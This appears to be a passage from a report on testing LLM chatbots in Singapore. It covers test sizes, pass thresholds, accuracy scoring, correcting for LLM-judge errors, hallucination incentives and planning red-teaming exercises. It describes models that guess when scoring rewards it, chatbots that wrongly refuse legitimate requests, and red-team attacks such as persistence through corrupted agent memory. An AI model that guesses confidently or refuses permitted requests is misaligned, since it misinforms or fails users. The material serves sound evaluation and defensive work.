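The sizes follow IMDA's rule of thumb of at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. According to the guide, no single number is right for every test, and the set has to stay small enough for people to review. Higher risks call for more edge cases and repeated runs, and the team should record the best, worst and average scores from those runs. A team with little money can run the full set once and repeat only some prompts, such as those that drew borderline answers.

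Ready-made tests are of similar size. AI Verify Foundation's *Starter Kit Cookbooks* lists the tests available in Moonshot, the foundation's open-source testing toolkit. They include 100 prompts for each of several kinds of harm, such as hate and self-harm, but only 25 on medical advice. The medical test counts advice without a disclaimer as unacceptable. A triage chatbot could therefore pass by adding a disclaimer to the wrong advice, so the hospital has to write its own cases.

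Testers measure accuracy by comparing the chatbot's output with an approved answer or the source documents, and they count how many attacks succeed. The plan's bias test is a perturbation test, in which the tester changes one characteristic and checks whether the decision changes. Parity testing compares outcomes across whole groups. In the pilot, the tester of MIND Interview's job-screening tool used impact ratios by sex and race. An impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group, so if a tool recommends 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.75.

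In triage, a gap between groups can be legitimate, because older patients may be sicker. Parity testing also needs a lot of data. With 100 people in each group, the gap between 40% and 30% is only about 1.5 standard errors, so it could be due to chance.

### How rare a failure a test can find

A team that has seen no failures can also use the formula for the chance of seeing at least one, 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, to find the failure rates that would have made that result unlikely. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 0.05 gives a *p* of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If *n* independent prompts produce no failures, the team can therefore be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

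| Prompts | Highest failure rate compatible with no failures (95% confidence) | Chance of seeing a failure if the true rate is 1% | Chance of seeing a failure if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 26% | 3% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 39% | 5% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 63% | 10% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 87% | 18% |
| 1,600 | 0.19% | Almost 100% | 80% |

A perfect score on 30 prompts is therefore compatible with a failure rate of almost one in ten. The hospital's hard gate for emergencies has a similar weakness, because only 40 of the 200 triage cases are emergencies. A chatbot that handled all 40 correctly might still misclassify about 7% of emergencies. To show that the misclassification rate is below 0.1%, the hospital would need about 3,000 emergency cases without a miss. Running the same 40 cases five times does not provide 200 independent cases, because a chatbot that handles a case correctly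 once will probably do so again.

If a chatbot fails three of the 100 self-harm prompts and then passes all 100 after a repair, the rule of three no longer applies, because the engineers knew the prompts when they made the repair. They need new prompts to find out whether they fixed the general weakness or only those three cases. IMDA acknowledges that a pass shows only that the developer has dealt with the known failures, and that others may remain.

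Detecting a 0.01% failure rate takes about 92,000 prompts, but the guide's figure is roughly 10,000. The footnote cites the pilot's main report, but the figure is not one of the pilot's findings. It comes from a guest article in the report by Safeer Mohiuddin, a co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI, who does not show how he calculated it. His figure would be about right for a failure rate of 0.1%, so he may have misplaced a decimal point.

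Mohiuddin concludes that testers should simulate large numbers of realistic edge cases. The two largest exercises in the pilot suggest that automated testing can handle 92,000 prompts, but scoring the answers is harder. At a failure rate of 0.01%, about nine of the 92,000 answers would be real failures. An LLM judge that wrongly flagged 1% of the acceptable answers would add about 920 false alarms, and people would have to read all the flagged answers to find the nine, assuming the judge had not missed any. Simulated prompts are also rarely independent, and testers learn much less from a thousand rewordings of one question than from a thousand different questions.

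### Litmus and its 95% default

IMDA's example of a working threshold comes from Litmus, a service that Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech) built for public bodies to test their own applications. Development teams can include it in their release process, although GovTech's web page *Litmus* labels it a proof of concept. It has 1,600 prompts designed to provoke unsafe or embarrassing answers on subjects such as security, politics and specialised advice. By default, an application passes if at least 95% of its answers are safe, so it can give up to 80 unsafe answers and still pass.

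IMDA defends the default as a realistic balance because most users will not attack a chatbot persistently and no application can resist every creative attack. The test prompts are also much more hostile than ordinary traffic, so a 5% failure rate does not mean that 5% of citizens get unsafe answers. If 100 of a chatbot's 100,000 monthly conversations were as hostile as the test prompts, a 5% failure rate would produce about five unsafe answers a month from those conversations.

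Whether five is acceptable depends on what the answers contain. Agencies can change the default, and teams must investigate and mitigate even a single failure on a high-stakes matter, such as harmful specialised advice, whatever the overall score. Without this rule, an application could pass with 80 dangerous answers. The failures could also all be in one subject. If the 1,600 prompts were divided equally among four subjects, an application could give unsafe answers to 80 of the 400 prompts on politics, a fifth of them, and still pass. IMDA therefore advises teams to break down their results by topic, type of harm or method of attack.

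The large test set makes the pass mark more reliable. An application whose true rate of safe answers is 94% should fail a 95% threshold, but it would pass by luck about 44% of the time with 100 independent prompts, compared with about 5% with 1,600. A team with a small test set can compensate by requiring a higher score, or by requiring the lower end of the confidence interval (the range likely to contain the true rate) to be above the threshold.

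IMDA also recommends confidence intervals, but discusses them for repeated runs. An interval based only on repeated runs of the same 50 prompts measures how much the application's answers vary between runs. It leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of prompts, which is often larger.

### Can an organisation always pass its own test?

An organisation that sets its own pass mark can set an easy one and lower it if it still fails, since IMDA explicitly allows thresholds to change after testing. A sceptic could reasonably conclude that a pass under this procedure proves nothing.

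IMDA says the team must set the threshold first, and must document any later change and base it on evidence. The team should tighten the threshold if, for example, an application meets it with 99% accuracy but the remaining 1% of answers are dangerous. The team may relax it if the failures do little harm or if another safeguard deals with them.

Suppose the hospital requires 98% of the chatbot's summaries to be complete, but only 96% are. The hospital then adds links to the source records, asks doctors to check them, and lowers the threshold to 95%. The lower threshold is legitimate if a trial shows that the doctors notice most of the omissions. Without that trial, the hospital has just lowered its standard to let the chatbot pass, even if it documents the change carefully.

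Documentation therefore helps only if someone independent reads it and can object. The pilot required an outside tester, but the Starter Kit is voluntary and is also meant for developers who test their own products. In the successor programme, IMDA and AI Verify Foundation do not share results with regulators unless the deployer or tester asks them to, and participants should not expect certification. An outsider may learn how a company set its threshold without learning its score. A pass is weak evidence for a customer deciding whether to trust the application unless the company also discloses the original threshold, the result and any changes.

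A common pass mark for all applications would prevent this kind of adjustment, but it would be too strict for a poetry generator or too lenient for a triage tool. Another option is to do without a pass mark. *Tech Edition*'s *Resaro and Partnership on AI push for practical AI quality assurance* describes one such method, the AI Solutions Quality Index, which rates each aspect of quality on a five-level scale. This makes it harder to hide a narrow pass, but someone still has to decide which level is good enough for release, and that person may be under the same pressure to approve the launch.

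A hospital could reduce the problem by having a clinical safety officer with no stake in the launch date approve the thresholds before testing and any changes afterwards. The officer could also require new evidence, such as the trial with doctors, before agreeing to relax a threshold.

### When to test again

IMDA describes test results as a snapshot and lists three occasions for retesting. The first is a significant change to the application, such as a new feature, language model, system prompt or connection to another system. The team should then repeat the original benchmarks. If the system prompt changes, the team should run the full set, even if the change was meant to fix one fault, because it may cause new failures elsewhere.

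User feedback can also trigger retesting. If patients' questions reveal a subject the tests did not cover, the hospital has to add it to the test set, because repeating the old tests would miss it.

IMDA also recommends scheduled reviews, more often for subjects that change quickly. Clinical guidance may need frequent reviews, in which the team updates both the documents the chatbot searches and the expected answers in the test set. If the expected answers are outdated, the test might mark a correct new answer as wrong. IMDA considers a small, targeted part of the original test set sufficient for a routine review.

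But a small review can easily miss a moderate decline. Suppose a supplier updates its model without telling the hospital, and the chatbot's failure rate rises from 2% to 5%. A sample of 50 prompts would then contain 2.5 failures on average, up from one, but there is still a 28% chance that it would contain at most one. The hospital could combine the results of several reviews to detect the decline, but it would find out later.

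## Singapore Airlines' search assistant: measuring factual accuracy

Long answers are hard to mark for accuracy because some parts can be right while others are wrong or missing. As an example of how to mark them, IMDA cites an independent test of the search assistant on Singapore Airlines' public website. The airline and IMDA worked on the test with Resaro, an outside testing company. Resaro's *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application* describes the method in enough detail for another airline to copy, but it gives no scores, so readers can't learn from it how often the assistant is wrong.

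### The assistant and its test questions

Passengers ask the assistant about travelling with the airline. Like the shoe shop's chatbot, it uses retrieval-augmented generation. An embedding model turns each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The assistant then searches the airline's curated databases, rather than the web, by keyword and by similarity of meaning.

Resaro considered five risks: inaccuracy, toxic output, bias, privacy violations and hostile prompts. The airline had already added safeguards, such as safety instructions before and after each passenger's question. Inaccuracy was still a key concern, because misinforming passengers about travel requirements could cost the airline money or damage its reputation. The airline had reached the same conclusion in its own risk assessment. Resaro therefore tested only whether the answers were accurate and complete.

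Staff in several of the airline's business units had written questions for its internal tests. The airline gave Resaro these questions, the correct answers and the documents that the assistant should retrieve for each one. Resaro used a language model to write more questions and answers. It also altered existing questions with misspellings and synonyms to test robustness. About two-thirds of the final 2,800 questions were entirely synthetic, and the rest were altered versions of the airline's.

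The set is large, but by this breakdown every question was either synthetic or a variation on one from the airline's staff. Real passengers leave out their destination, use the wrong name for a fare or describe two problems in one message. Synthetic questions are also likely to be too easy, because a model that writes a question from a policy page produces one that the page answers, whereas passengers often ask about things that no page covers. A team with access to search logs should include some questions exactly as customers typed them.

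IMDA says the test combined automated measures with "domain expert review", but it is unclear what experts reviewed. Resaro's account mentions no such review, although the airline's staff supplied the original questions. Expert review would be most useful for the synthetic reference answers, because a mistake in them would make a correct answer look wrong.

### Splitting an answer into claims

Resaro scored the answers in four steps:

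1. A language model splits the assistant's answer and the reference answer into claims, which are single factual statements.
2. An LLM judge looks for each of the assistant's claims in the reference answer. The share it finds is the precision.
3. The judge looks for each reference claim in the assistant's answer. The share it finds is the recall, or completeness.
4. The tester combines the two scores into an F1 score, which is 2 × precision × completeness ÷ (precision + completeness).

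Imagine that a passenger asks whether she can take her guitar into the cabin. The airline's policy (invented here) contains five relevant claims.

| Expected claim | Assistant's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A guitar up to 100 cm long can go in the cabin | The same | Right |
| A longer guitar needs its own seat | The same | Right |
| The passenger must book that seat by phone | The same | Right |
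| She must book at least 48 hours before departure | At least 24 hours before departure | Wrong |
| The extra seat carries no baggage allowance | Not mentioned | Missing |

The assistant made four claims and three were right, so its precision is 75%. It gave three of the five expected claims, so its completeness is 60%. The F1 score is 67%.

These figures give every claim equal weight. The wrong deadline could leave the passenger without a seat for her guitar, while the missing baggage rule would matter only if she had hoped to bring another bag. Resaro says a future version of its method could account for the relative importance of claims. Until then, a team can mark critical claims by hand and report errors in them separately. In its test of Tookitaki's anti-money-laundering assistant, Resaro concentrated on amounts, dates, names and critical instructions.

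Scores also depend on how the model splits the text. If it splits the wrong deadline into two wrong claims, precision falls from 75% to 60%, although the answer is the same. Splitting can also change the meaning. In IMDA's example, the original sentence says customers can get a refund for headphones but must return them within 14 days. One of the claims split from it, "You can get a refund for your wireless headphones", omits the condition. A judge that saw only this claim could accept it for a customer who had bought the headphones a month earlier. The tester should therefore read a sample of the split claims before trusting the scores, and keep conditions attached to the rules they limit.

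An assistant can include most of the expected claims and still give many incomplete answers. Resaro explains that a recall of 0.95 would mean 95% of the expected claims appeared in the answers. If every answer should contain five claims and omissions are independent, only 0.95<sup>5</sup>, or 77%, of the answers are complete. Without independence, the share of complete answers could be as low as 75%, if the assistant never omits more than one claim per answer, or as high as 95%, if it omits all five whenever it omits any. A validation report should give both the share of claims included and the share of complete answers.

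### When completeness exceeds 100%

IMDA's formula for completeness divides the number of accurate claims in the output by the number of claims in the expected output. This works in the guitar example, but overstates completeness when the assistant adds accurate claims that aren't in the expected output. If it gave all five expected claims and added two accurate ones about lounge access, the formula would yield 7/5, or 140%.

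A score of 140% is obviously wrong, but the formula can also produce errors that are harder to notice and therefore more dangerous. An answer with three of the five expected claims and two true but irrelevant ones scores 5/5, or 100%, even though the passenger never learned about the booking deadline or the baggage rule. Only claims that match an expected claim should count towards completeness, and each expected claim should count only once. Resaro's procedure meets this requirement because the judge checks the answer for each claim on the expected list.

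Resaro and IMDA define precision differently. If an answer contains all five expected claims and two other true claims, its precision is 5/7, or 71%, under Resaro's definition, because the extra claims are not in the reference answer. Under IMDA's definition, its precision is 100%. Resaro's stricter definition discourages rambling, but it penalizes an irrelevant true claim as much as an invented rule, so the tester needs another measure to tell them apart.

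Some methods use less computing power but compare words instead of claims, so they ignore meaning, as fixed rules do. "Guitars are not allowed in the cabin" contains all six words of "Guitars are allowed in the cabin", so the F1 score for word overlap is 92%, although the sentences contradict each other. Word overlap can still be useful where exact wording matters. The developers of GPT-Legal, a Singaporean tool that summarises court judgments, used it to check legal phrasing, a separate method to check facts, and human reviewers to catch subtle errors.

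### Faithful to the wrong page

Resaro also measures faithfulness, which is another name for grounding. The judge checks each claim in the answer against the documents the assistant retrieved. An invented rule fails this check, but a true statement from the airline's lounge page passes even if it is irrelevant to the question.

A grounded answer can still be out of date. Suppose the airline extends the minimum notice for booking a seat for a guitar from 48 to 72 hours but forgets to update the page in the assistant's database. The assistant's answer of "48 hours" is then wrong but gets a grounding score of 100%.

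An accuracy test would catch this error only if its reference answers came from a source other than the outdated page. If a language model wrote them from that page, they would also say 48 hours, and the assistant would score 100% on accuracy too. This could easily happen with synthetic test data, because a company's knowledge base is the most convenient source of questions and answers. IMDA recommends using the knowledge base as one way to create a test set, but also tells teams to keep it and the reference answers current. A better safeguard is to have the department that sets the policy check the reference answers.

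Under Singapore Airlines' *Terms of Use for SIA AI-powered Features* (2026), the airline's other terms and policies prevail if they conflict with an AI-generated answer, so reference answers should come from those policies. The airline also excludes any warranty of accuracy and tells customers not to rely on the output as their only source of information. If the assistant overstates a baggage allowance, the passenger has to pay the difference under these terms. Air Canada lost the Moffatt case even though its policy page was correct, but that was a Canadian decision, and Singapore law governs these terms.

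When an organisation has no reference answers, grounding may be the only one of these measures it can use. For example, a human resources chatbot might answer from policies that change too often for anyone to maintain a full set of expected answers. The team should then report the result as grounding, not accuracy.

### Testing the search separately

Resaro tested the search on its own to separate its faults from those of the language model. It used two measures: retrieval precision, the share of retrieved documents that are relevant, and retrieval recall, the share of necessary documents that are retrieved. If a question needs three documents and the search returns five, including two of those three, precision is 2/5, or 40%, and recall is 2/3, or 67%.

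IMDA advises teams to prioritise recall at first, because language models are usually good at ignoring irrelevant material but cannot use a document they never received. If recall is high and the answers are still inaccurate, the search may be returning too much. The order of the results can also matter. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, tests of an application from the company Unique in Singapore's pilot included the mean reciprocal rank. This is the average, across searches, of 1 divided by the position of the first relevant result. If that result comes first, second and fourth in three searches, the score is (1 + 1/2 + 1/4) ÷ 3, or 0.58.

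To measure recall, the tester must know which documents the search should have found. A synthetic question identifies one such document, since the page it was written from must be relevant. But another page may answer the question equally well, and the test would then count a good result as a failure. An airline that repeats its baggage rules on many pages would often have this problem.

Together, the measures help to locate a fault:

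| Did the search find the right page? | Is the answer grounded? | Is it accurate? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | The page or the reference answer is out of date |
| Yes | No | No | The model ignored or misread the page |
| No | Yes | No | The model relied on the wrong page |
| No | No | Yes | The model answered from its training text |

An outside tester needs access to the retrieved documents to complete this table. AI Verify Foundation's *Verify AI* (2025), a case study of a chatbot test, lists the lack of such access as an obstacle to finding the causes of hallucinations. A company that hires a tester should therefore agree to share its search logs as well as the answers.

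### Questions the assistant should decline

An airline's assistant should not answer every question. IMDA recommends testing with some questions outside the application's subject, where the expected output is a refusal or a standard fallback message. The most informative ones are just outside that subject. For a flight-booking application, IMDA suggests requests to book a hotel or to cancel someone else's ticket.

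On-topic questions that the documents don't answer are harder to handle. GovTech has built a free tool, KnowOrNot, to test how models respond to them. It creates questions and answers from a knowledge base, then removes the relevant information one piece at a time and checks whether the model still answers. If the guitar page is removed, the airline's assistant should say that it doesn't know. If it still gives the correct rule, it is probably relying on its training text.

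An assistant that declined everything would get a perfect score on these tests, so the team also has to count wrongful refusals. In the Singapore pilot, the test of Changi Airport's application measured the share of refused requests that it should have answered, given its purpose and documents. If it refused 100 requests and 30 were legitimate, the rate would be 30%.

Resaro doesn't describe any questions that the assistant should have declined, and its claim-based measures would not suit them. A refusal contains no factual claims, so its precision is undefined (0 divided by 0) and its completeness is zero. The team should score refusals separately and report how many there were. Otherwise, the assistant's average precision could improve if it declined the difficult questions.

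### How a judge's mistakes change the result

Resaro used language models to judge thousands of answers but does not report how often their judgments were wrong. Even a fairly accurate judge can distort the result considerably.

For example, an assistant might give 2,000 answers, of which 100 (5%) are wrong. A judge that flags 80% of the wrong answers and 5% of the correct ones would flag 80 wrong answers and 95 correct ones, or 175 in total. The reported error rate would be 8.75%, and more than half of the flagged answers would be correct. An airline with a 6% limit would reject the assistant even though its true error rate is 5%.

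Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a correction that statisticians first developed to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

true accuracy = (*p* + *q*<sub>0</sub> − 1) ÷ (*q*<sub>0</sub> + *q*<sub>1</sub> − 1)

Here *p* is the share of all answers that the judge accepts, *q*<sub>1</sub> is the share of good answers it accepts, and *q*<sub>0</sub> is the share of wrong answers it rejects. In the example, *p* is 0.9125, *q*<sub>1</sub> is 0.95 and *q*<sub>0</sub> is 0.80. The formula gives 0.7125 ÷ 0.75, or 0.95, which is the true accuracy.

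*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the derivation. The judge accepts an answer either when it is correct and the judge is right, or when it is wrong and the judge misses the error. If θ is the true accuracy, then *p* = *q*<sub>1</sub>θ + (1 − *q*<sub>0</sub>)(1 − θ). Solving for θ gives the formula.

The same equation shows that a judge can make a poor assistant look better than it is. With these error rates, a system with 60% accuracy scores 65%, because the judge marks a fifth of its many wrong answers as correct. A system with 95% accuracy scores 91.25%, so the measured gap between the two systems is about 26 percentage points, when the true gap is 35.

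### How many answers people should check

To find *q*<sub>0</sub> and *q*<sub>1</sub>, people have to label a sample of answers that the judge has also scored. They can label 200 answers chosen at random, about ten of which will be wrong if the error rate is 5%. The sample gives only estimates of the judge's two error rates, so the corrected result is uncertain too. With Lee and colleagues' variance formula, the corrected error rate in the example would be 5%, plus or minus about 4.6 percentage points at 95% confidence.

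The team could get a better estimate by using the experts' labels alone, which give an error rate of 5% plus or minus about 3 points. The judge-based estimate is worse mainly because of false alarms. With 190 good answers in the sample, the judge's false-alarm rate is uncertain by about 3 points, and the correction increases that uncertainty by dividing it by 0.75.

Lee and colleagues found the same problem with real judges. They used data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. The correction reduced the bias in the scores of all six models they studied. But it would not have given a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels alone for any of the seven judges they examined. One of the judges did meet the condition for a more precise estimate on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. Both benchmarks test preference, so a judge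 that checks airline policies may do better or worse.

The judge is still useful for finding errors. An expert who reads the 175 flagged answers in the example will find 80 wrong ones, compared with about nine in 175 random answers. A team can therefore measure the error rate with a random human-labelled sample and use the judge's flags to find out what is going wrong.

A corrected judge is also more useful if the team can reuse its error rates in later tests. Lee and colleagues show that the correction remains unbiased when the assistant's accuracy changes, as long as the judge's error rates on good and bad answers stay the same. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that this condition matters a great deal when a tester applies one set of error rates to several models, especially if the judge is weak.

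For example, the airline might switch to a model that writes more fluently, so that the judge wrongly flags only 2% of good answers instead of 5%. If the true error rate is still 5%, the judge flags 5.9% of the answers, and the correction with the old figures gives an error rate of 1.2%. The airline would report a large improvement even though the answers were no more accurate than before. People should label a new sample whenever the model changes.

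All these calculations treat the human labels as correct. If two of the airline's experts disagree about whether an answer is misleading, they have to agree on a label before anyone can measure the judge against it. Resaro's judge also scored claims instead of whole answers. The same correction works for each kind of check, but the claims within an answer tend to be right or wrong together, so the true uncertainty is larger than the formula gives.

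### What public tests add

Public benchmarks give a team ready-made questions and a way to compare models. SimpleQA, which IMDA lists among its examples, asks short factual questions that a model has to answer from what it learned in training. SimpleQA Verified is a cleaned-up version of it. Google DeepMind's FACTS suite is broader, with separate tests for answers based on training, web searches, supplied documents and images.

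The results on supplied documents would be the most relevant to the airline, since its assistant works from retrieved pages. They could help it choose a language model before it builds anything, but they could not replace Resaro's test because they don't cover the airline's rules or its search system. A model that scores well on memory might even be a worse choice if it relied on that memory when the search failed. IMDA is developing benchmarks on Singapore's general facts and laws, but still strongly encourages teams to write their own questions for specialised applications.

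### Rewarding the assistant for "I don't know"

Many benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this encourages models to make things up. A guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Developers who train and select models for high scores will therefore end up with models that guess. Nine of the ten popular evaluations that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the other gave partial credit.

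Search doesn't remove this incentive. When the assistant finds no clear answer in the documents, a guess still has a better expected score than a refusal.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating in each question how confident the model should be before it answers. If the required confidence is *t*, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If an answer has a probability *c* of being right, its expected score is *c* − (1 − *c*) × *t*/(1 − *t*), which is positive only if *c* is greater than *t*. The formula gives a penalty of 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%, although the paper lists the penalty at 75% as 2 points.

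The penalty can reverse the ranking of two systems. Suppose two assistants are each asked the same 100 questions. On the 80 they are most likely to answer correctly, both get 76 right and 4 wrong. The cautious assistant declines the other 20, while the guessing assistant answers them and gets 4 right and 16 wrong.

| Required confidence | Penalty for a wrong answer | Cautious assistant | Guessing assistant |
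|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 76 | 80 |
| 50% | 1 | 72 | 60 |
| 75% | 3 | 64 | 20 |
| 90% | 9 | 40 | −100 |

Without a penalty, the airline would choose the assistant that misinforms five times as many passengers.

Choosing the threshold is one difficulty. Kalai and colleagues accept that the penalty would ideally reflect the harm a wrong answer causes, but consider this impractical for general benchmarks because the harm depends on the use. An airline that tests a single application can at least estimate the harm. If a referral to staff costs $5 and a wrong answer costs the passenger and the airline $100 on average, the assistant should answer only when its chance of being wrong is below 5%. The threshold is then 95% and the penalty is 19 points. A wrong answer about visas would cost far more than one about lounge opening hours, so the airline might set a different threshold for each.

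The proposal also depends on whether models can judge their own confidence. Kalai and colleagues suggest checking this by comparing a model's accuracy and error rates at different thresholds, but they leave open whether existing models would pass. They argue for the new scoring mathematically and do not test whether it would lead developers to produce more truthful models. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) supports their diagnosis and adds that training can worsen the problem by rewarding long, confident answers.

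Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had already proposed an approach that needs no threshold. They train a model to state its confidence as a number, and reward it for both correct answers and realistic confidence. They score the confidence with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. A wrong answer stated with 90% confidence scores 0.81, and one stated with 50% confidence scores 0.25. They report that this improved both accuracy and the match between confidence and results.

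A passenger would probably not want a percentage after every sentence, and Kalai and colleagues warn that stated probabilities can sound unnatural. But the airline could use the percentage internally and send the passenger to staff whenever it fell below a set level. A good reply may also be a clarifying question. If a passenger asks about "my bag" without saying whether it is cabin or checked baggage, the assistant should ask which one she means. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their three categories of correct, incorrect and "I don't know" do not cover such questions, so a team that adopts their scoring has to add a category for them.

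## The Japanese and OWASP guides: planning and recording a red-teaming exercise

Resaro tested the airline's search assistant only for accuracy and completeness. An organisation also needs red teaming if it wants to know what a hostile user could make its chatbot do. Two public guides describe how to run a red-teaming exercise from start to finish.

The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) divides the work into 15 steps in three processes: planning and preparation, planning and conducting attacks, and reporting and improvement. According to its companion, the *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety Detailed Explanation Document* (2025), the institute tried the method on a chatbot with retrieval-augmented generation and used the lessons in the guide's current version, 1.10.

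The other guide comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes free guidance on software security. OWASP's *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation* page lists version 1.0 of its GenAI Red Teaming Manual, the successor to the *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025). NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, describes the manual's eight phases and says that the draft was open for public comment in July 2026. The phases correspond roughly to the Japanese steps as follows.

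| Work | Japanese steps | OWASP phases |
|---|---|---|
| Plan and authorise | 1–5: decision, budget, plan, test environment, escalation | Planning and Scoping |
| Study the system and choose scenarios | 3, 6 and 7: system diagram, risk scenarios, attack scenarios | Reconnaissance and Fingerprinting; Surface Mapping |
| Attack and keep records | 8 and 9 | Exploitation; Persistence and Escalation |
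| Assess the harm and report | 11–13 | Post-Exploitation and Impact; Evaluation and Reporting |
| Clean up, repair and re-test | 10, 14 and 15 | Post-Engagement and Remediation |

The OWASP guide devotes a phase to testing whether an attack can persist beyond a single chat, for instance by corrupting an agent's memory or tools. The Japanese guide covers planted data but has no separate step for persistence, so a team that tests an agent should add one. The Japanese guide is more detailed about management, with steps for budgeting, contracting outside testers and approving fixes. NeuralTrust's summary mentions rules of engagement but none of these steps.

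### Objectives and scope

Suppose the online shoe shop is about to connect its refund chatbot to the live payment system. Under the Japanese procedure, either the manager responsible for the chatbot or the security department writes a proposal for the red-teaming exercise, giving its purpose, the threats, the schedule and the cost. Senior management then decides whether to approve it.

The Japan AI Safety Institute recommends testing the whole system, not just the supplier's model. How much the testers know can vary by component. The shop rents its language model, so the testers can test it only as a black box. They can read the code of the shop's own refund tool, so they can do white-box testing on it. Black-box testing is closer to an outsider's position, but white-box testing gives the testers a better chance of finding a fault in a short exercise.

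The team also has to choose whether to attack the live system or a copy. Attacks on the live chatbot could slow it down for customers or, if it learns from conversations, damage its later answers. A copy avoids both problems but may have different filters or permissions, so the results may not apply to the live system. For the refund chatbot, a copy with a dummy payment system is the obvious choice, provided someone checks that its permissions match the live version's.

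The plan should state how much proof the testers need. They might only confirm that the system contains a component with a known weakness, gather evidence that an attack would probably work, or carry out the attack. Some attacks are prohibited regardless of the plan. For example, a supplier's terms may limit the number of queries, and the institute warns against overloading a service that other customers use.

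An exercise can be targeted or open-ended. In a targeted exercise, the shop might test whether anyone can get a cash refund the policy forbids. In an open-ended one, it might give two testers a week to find anything that could cost money or embarrass the company. The institute recommends broad coverage before release but accepts exercises on a single threat afterwards.

Singapore's 2024 challenge on cultural bias, with participants from nine countries, was a targeted exercise. Such an exercise needs a taxonomy, an agreed list of the kinds of bias that count. Otherwise, a tester in one country may report a joke about regional accents as bias while a tester in another ignores it, and the organisers cannot combine their reports. The exercise also needs people who know each language and culture, since outsiders can easily miss stereotypes that local readers recognise. Even with both, the number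 of reports may depend on how many testers each country has and how persistent they are, so 40 reports from one country and 20 from another would not show that a model is twice as biased about the first.

### Who takes part, and how independent they are

The red team in the Japanese guide has two main roles. An attack planner designs and carries out the attacks, and needs to know both AI systems and conventional computer security. Experts on the system and its field, such as data scientists, or doctors and pharmacists for a medical application, help identify which failures would do real harm. For the shoe shop, the field expert would be an experienced returns-desk employee who knows which excuses customers already try on staff.

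The guide represents ordinary users mainly through personas, which are invented profiles of typical users that help the team imagine what people might type and how a bad answer would affect them. It also suggests including people from a range of cultural backgrounds when the service will be widely available. Personas cost little, but the people who write them also design the tests, so the personas and the tests have the same blind spots. A few real customers paid to spend an hour with the test copy would probably make confused and contradictory requests that no specialist would think of.

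According to the Japan AI Safety Institute, the attack planner must be independent of the manager who develops or provides the system. The manager still has a lot of influence. He or she supplies the information about the system, helps decide the scope and duration of the exercise, and checks the red team's report for factual errors. The manager then writes the final report, which adds the business impact and may go to senior management, and is responsible for the repairs.

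Much of this is unavoidable, because nobody knows the system better. But a manager with a launch date to meet could describe a serious finding as minor, and executives who read only the final report would not notice. The organization can prevent this by attaching the red team's original report to the manager's and asking the attack planner to approve any change to a severity rating.

### Written authorisation and stop rules

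Testers who attack a system without permission may break the law or their supplier's terms, so the shop should authorise the test in writing, naming the testers, the systems they may attack, the dates and the forbidden methods. If it hires outsiders, the Japan AI Safety Institute advises a contract that covers confidential information and security measures, prohibits subcontracting, allows audits where necessary and states who is liable if something breaks.

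Before the attacks begin, the team agrees on "stop/go criteria" and on whom to call if the system behaves unexpectedly. The institute leaves each organisation to set its own criteria. The shop might stop the exercise if a test refund reaches the live payment system, if a tester sees a real customer's data, or if the agent contacts any system outside the test copy. Anyone on the team should be able to stop the exercise, but only the named manager should be able to restart it.

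A real attack may occur during the exercise, and staff could mistake it for part of the test. Testers should log when they test and which accounts they use, so that the security department can quickly tell their activity from an attacker's. If they find a critical weakness, they should report it at once, without waiting for the written report.

The institute allows the team to ask for monitoring settings or alerts to be temporarily removed, because the attacks could flood the security department with warnings. But it also asks for the report to record whether the system's operators detected each successful attack, and the team can't determine this with the alerts switched off. The shop could leave them on and send them to a separate mailbox, which would show what the staff would have seen. At the end, the testers ask the managers to delete temporary accounts and restore any defences they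 have relaxed.

### The system diagram and the threat model

A threat model lists who might attack a system, what they might want and which parts they can reach. The Japan AI Safety Institute starts with a diagram of how information moves between the language model and everything connected to it. In the shoe shop, a customer's message and uploaded receipt pass through an input filter to the model, which also receives excerpts from the policy pages. The model's reply goes through an output filter to the customer, and its refund decisions go to the payment tool.

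The team can then ask who can change each input. Customers control their messages and receipts, but not the policy pages. Marketing staff may be able to edit those pages, so a careless or malicious employee could change the refund rules for every customer. Following the guide, the team also identifies each component's supplier, version and permissions.

The risk depends heavily on what happens to the model's output. A successful attack on a chatbot that only displays text produces a bad answer, but the same attack can move money or run harmful commands if another system acts on the output. A payment tool that can refund any order for any amount is therefore more dangerous than one limited to the current customer's order.

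Both guides recommend checking the diagram against published lists of common weaknesses, including OWASP's Top 10 for LLM applications. OWASP (2026) has since announced a new edition, which draws on thousands of real incidents as well as expert opinion. "Excessive agency", the risk of giving a system more power to act than it should have, now ranks third. A co-founder of the security company Zenity says that expert opinion and the incident data match most clearly on this risk.

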